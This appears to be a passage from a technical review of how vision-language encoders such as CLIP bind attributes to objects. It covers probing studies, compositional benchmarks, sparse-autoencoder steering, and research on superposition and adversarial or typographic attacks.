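Low scores on swapped captions could mean that the image encoder has lost the pairing, or that it has kept the pairing in a form that can't be detected by comparison with caption vectors. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Formalizing the Binding Problem* by training networks to identify the objects in an image from an encoder's activations.

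The measure covers only information about which colour goes with which shape, not which colours and shapes occur. If a scene is known to contain two objects, with red, green, square and circle each occurring once, there are two possible pairings and one bit of uncertainty. A representation has 100% of the binding information if it determines the pairing, and 0% if it leaves both pairings equally likely. On scenes with up to seven colours and seven shapes, CLIP ViT-L/14 had 47.7% of the binding information with 224-pixel images and 56.4% with 336-pixel images. DINOv2 had 41.8%.

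These figures come from the class token combined with the average of the patch vectors in the last layer. CLIP's embedding uses only the class token, so it may contain less information. A more powerful probe might recover more from the same activations. Huang and colleagues point out that the encoder does not necessarily use the information a probe can decode.

The share fell as the number of colours and shapes rose. Interference between crowded features would produce this result, but an encoder that learned the pairings of only a few objects at a time could also produce it.

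In tests on DINOv2 using scenes with 18 objects, a linear probe on the class token recovered only 0.8% of the binding information, a quadratic probe 37.9% and a deeper network 42.4%. A probe that could select among all the patch vectors recovered 94.1%. Most of the binding information was therefore available in the patch vectors but missing from the class token.

If CLIP's class token is similar, the gap between linear and quadratic probes could explain part of CLIP's difficulty in matching attributes to objects. For a fixed caption, the similarity score is a linear function of the image's embedding, so it can't include the products of coordinates that a quadratic probe can use to test whether red and square belong to the same object.

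### What CLIP has not learned about combinations

CLIP does better at encoding pairings in simpler scenes. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied scenes with two objects and found that CLIP ViT-B/32's embedding is close to a sum of one vector per object. These sums explained 84% of the variance for rendered images and 92% for captions, compared with 71% and 84% for sums of vectors for individual attributes, such as red and square. The object vectors therefore contain some information about which attributes belong together, but attribute sums still explain most of the variance, and they are the same for two captions that differ only in which object has which attribute.

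A linear probe identified the objects from CLIP's image embedding with 96% accuracy. Accuracy was still 85% after Uselis and colleagues subtracted the attribute vectors, but fell to 1% after they subtracted the object vectors. Training accounts for only part of the probe's accuracy, since a probe on an untrained image encoder reached 71%.

The image and caption encoders can each represent a red square distinctly but in different ways. Uselis and colleagues suggest that their representations of new combinations are more likely to match when both encoders build object vectors from attributes by a simple rule. To look for such a rule, they trained small networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from lists of attributes, then tested the predictions on objects missing from the training set, such as red squares when the network had seen only other red objects and other squares. The predicted image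 embeddings usually had the right attributes but identified the right objects less than 20% of the time.

They then trained encoders from scratch with a contrastive loss, using lists of symbols to represent scenes of one or two objects. With 400 possible objects, the encoders needed training on about half of them to recognise the rest reliably. With 125,000, raising the share used in training from 30% to 40% increased accuracy on unseen objects from below chance to nearly perfect. Products of attribute vectors described the successful encoders well, much as in the table of coloured shapes, and encoders trained on pixels gave similar results.

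These encoders had 512-dimensional embeddings, the same size as CLIP ViT-B/32's. They handled 125,000 objects, which suggests that CLIP's failures on two-object scenes aren't caused by too small an embedding. But the test compared each correct object only with versions with swapped attributes, not with all the other objects, so it doesn't show that the embedding stores 125,000 separately readable features.

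The training also favoured binding more than CLIP's does. The encoders learned to match scenes with descriptions of single objects and attributes, so training rewarded them for detecting whether a scene contained, for example, a red square. CLIP usually has to match a whole caption, and the individual words are often enough for that. The experiment shows that encoders with a single output vector can learn binding, but it does not separate the effect of the wider coverage of combinations from that of the shorter descriptions.

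### Rewarding single phrases

A similar change to the objective also helps a published encoder. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned SigLIP ViT-B/16 with two additional losses. The first trains the image vector to match each noun phrase in the caption, such as "a red couch", separately. The second matches a phrase with a mixture of patch vectors chosen for their similarity to it, so the encoder has to link colour and object before pooling. Both losses apply only in training, and the finished encoder works like ordinary SigLIP.

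For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the same images and captions with the ordinary sigmoid loss.

| Test | Original SigLIP | Ordinary loss | Added phrase losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, all swaps | 65.8% | 69.7% | 73.1% |
| SugarCrepe, attribute swaps | 71.5% | 74.2% | 78.8% |
| SugarCrepe++, swaps | 48.0% | 49.8% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 75.9% | 73.5% |

In SugarCrepe, a model picks which of two captions fits an image, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. SugarCrepe++ requires the model to score both of two differently worded correct captions above a wrong one, which lowers chance accuracy to about a third.

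The added losses raised accuracy on attribute swaps by 4.6 percentage points over the ordinary loss. Nearly all of this gain came from matching the whole image with noun phrases, which reached 78.5% accuracy on its own. New data also helped, since fine-tuning on it with the ordinary loss accounted for more than half of the improvement on all SugarCrepe swaps.

The losses helped even more with captions that contained an added attribute, where accuracy rose from 87.0% to 94.9%. Recognising that an attribute is absent from the image doesn't require binding, so part of the benefit may come from recognising individual features better. Pham and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between seeds.

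The experiment supports the view that binding depends partly on what the loss rewards. It doesn't show whether shared neurons play a part, because Pham and colleagues didn't measure sharing or superposition. Comparing the two fine-tuned encoders could test this, since they had the same starting weights and training data. If performance on attribute swaps improved while colours and shapes shared as many hidden neurons as before, less sharing couldn't explain the improvement.

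NegCLIP, in the CompoSET table, changes the reward more directly by adding captions with swapped phrases as wrong answers during training. Delisle and Perona conclude that this doesn't carry over to their benchmark, because NegCLIP scores below OpenCLIP B/16. But NegCLIP is a B/32 model, and it scores 7.0%, compared with 4.4% for CLIP B/32. The swapped captions may therefore have helped a little, although the additional training itself could also have contributed.

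### Steering CLIP through its latents

Researchers can also change an encoder's activations and observe the effect on its output. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) did this with CLIP ViT-B/32, using autoencoders with 49,152 latents trained on the residual stream. They set one latent at a time to a high value at every position and measured how an image's similarities to 5,000 words changed. One latent shifted nearly all the probability to the word "dragon".

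A latent counted as steerable if its effect was concentrated on roughly ten words or fewer. In the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 latents tested (11%) were steerable, and the proportion was similar for neurons (the layer's original coordinates). In a sample of a quarter of each, the latents could steer the output towards about 550 words and the neurons towards about 50.

The autoencoder does better mainly because it has more units. A quarter of the 768 coordinates is only 192, so each coordinate reached more words on average than each latent. These "neurons" are again coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden neurons.

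Joseph and colleagues also set latents to zero to correct specific mistakes. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task was to classify people as male or female without relying on hair colour, so they zeroed latents that were more active for blond people. In Waterbirds, a dataset of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, they zeroed latents associated with the background. The table shows accuracy for the group classified least accurately, such as people whose hair colour is unusual for their gender in the data.

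| Task | No change | Original coordinates set to zero | Latents set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, layer 7 | 77.78% | 77.78% | 81.11% |
| Waterbirds, layer 2 | 22.43% | 22.43% | 24.61% |

The percentages are consistent with worst groups of 180 photographs in CelebA and 642 in Waterbirds, so the improvements amount to about six and 14 more correct answers, respectively. The table uses the best layer for each task and the best autoencoder for that layer. All 12 layers showed some improvement on CelebA, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the tests all used the same photographs. When Joseph and colleagues allowed accuracy in other groups to fall by up to 4%, worst-group accuracy reached 86.67% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds.

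They had more success against typographic attacks, in which a misleading word written on a picture changes CLIP's answer. They switched off 495 latents associated with text, about 1% of the total, and compared the results with Defense-Prefix, which inserts a learned token before each class name. The table gives accuracy on three collections of attacked images.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
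|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Text latents off | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Removing these latents lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by only 0.7 percentage points, so it did little damage to the features needed to name objects.

These results show that latents can isolate hair colour or written text better than single coordinates can, but not that superposition caused the original errors. CLIP may use blond hair as evidence of gender because the two are correlated in its training data, and it could do so even if each had its own neuron. A further control would be to remove a single direction from the residual stream, given by the difference between the average activations for blond people and for everyone else. If that worked equally well, the gain wouldn't depend on the autoencoder.

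### Two interpretations at once

"Superposition" can also mean that an image activates two interpretations at the same time. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* uses the word this way for pictures such as the duck–rabbit, which looks like either animal. The study examined LLaVA-1.6-7B, which passes activations from CLIP's image encoder to a language model. Using a sparse autoencoder, the study found one set of latents for each interpretation, and both sets were active for 50 of 69 ambiguous pictures.

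Finding two interpretations active together doesn't show that they share neurons or interfere with each other. If an encoder has one neuron for ducks and another for rabbits, both can respond to the duck–rabbit image. Their directions are perpendicular, so this isn't superposition in the sense of more features than dimensions. Conversely, the triangle of red, green and blue is in superposition even when only one colour is present, because it has three features in two dimensions.

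The study also changed the latents in CLIP's layer 22 and generated new captions with LLaVA. For duck–rabbit pictures that LLaVA normally described in only one way, the change reversed the description in 33% of cases. It never reversed the description for pictures that look like either a young or an old woman, although CLIP usually represented both interpretations. For those pictures, which interpretation LLaVA describes seems to depend more on the language model. An error in a system built on CLIP may therefore arise after the image encoder, so it can't count as evidence of interference in CLIP without a test of the encoder itself.

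### Superposition and small changes to images

Elhage and colleagues suggested that attackers could exploit interference. If a "dog" direction overlaps slightly with hundreds of others, an attacker could activate each of those a little, and the small errors might add up to a false reading for "dog". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this explanation of adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to mislead a network.

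The first experiments used the same kind of toy model, compressing 100 features into 20 neurons. Rarer features again led to more superposition, and the models generally became easier to attack. However, vulnerability dropped when features settled into opposite pairs. Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs used in the attack, so superposition was not the only thing that varied.

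Gorton and Lewis then tested whether robustness also affects superposition by training toy models on attacked inputs. This training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of models they examined closely, average interference was half as large in the robust model. They therefore found that superposition and robustness affect each other in toy models.

Gorton and Lewis tested only the second direction in real networks. They took versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths, and used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy for superposition. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition.

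The lower error has another plausible explanation, though Gorton and Lewis could think of none. Adversarial training may concentrate a network's activity in fewer directions, which makes it easier to reconstruct even if the features overlap as much as before. Gorton and Lewis gave every network's activations the same scale, but this doesn't remove differences in how concentrated the activity is. Bereska and colleagues counted effective features instead and found that adversarial training could raise their number in late layers of the same type of network.

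Attacked images also activated more latents. In the last stage of the ordinary ResNet18, a strong attack raised the average number from 126 to 351, and a weaker one only to 128. Widespread interference would produce such an increase, but so would any attack that pushes activations far from those of normal images, because the autoencoder had not learned to represent such unusual activations sparsely.

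None of these experiments used an image-text encoder. CLIP's vulnerability to typographic attacks is different, because the misleading words are plainly visible and CLIP may read them correctly. An image of a dog with "piggy bank" written on it contains evidence for both "dog" and "piggy bank", so CLIP could choose the wrong caption even if its features for dogs and written words didn't overlap.
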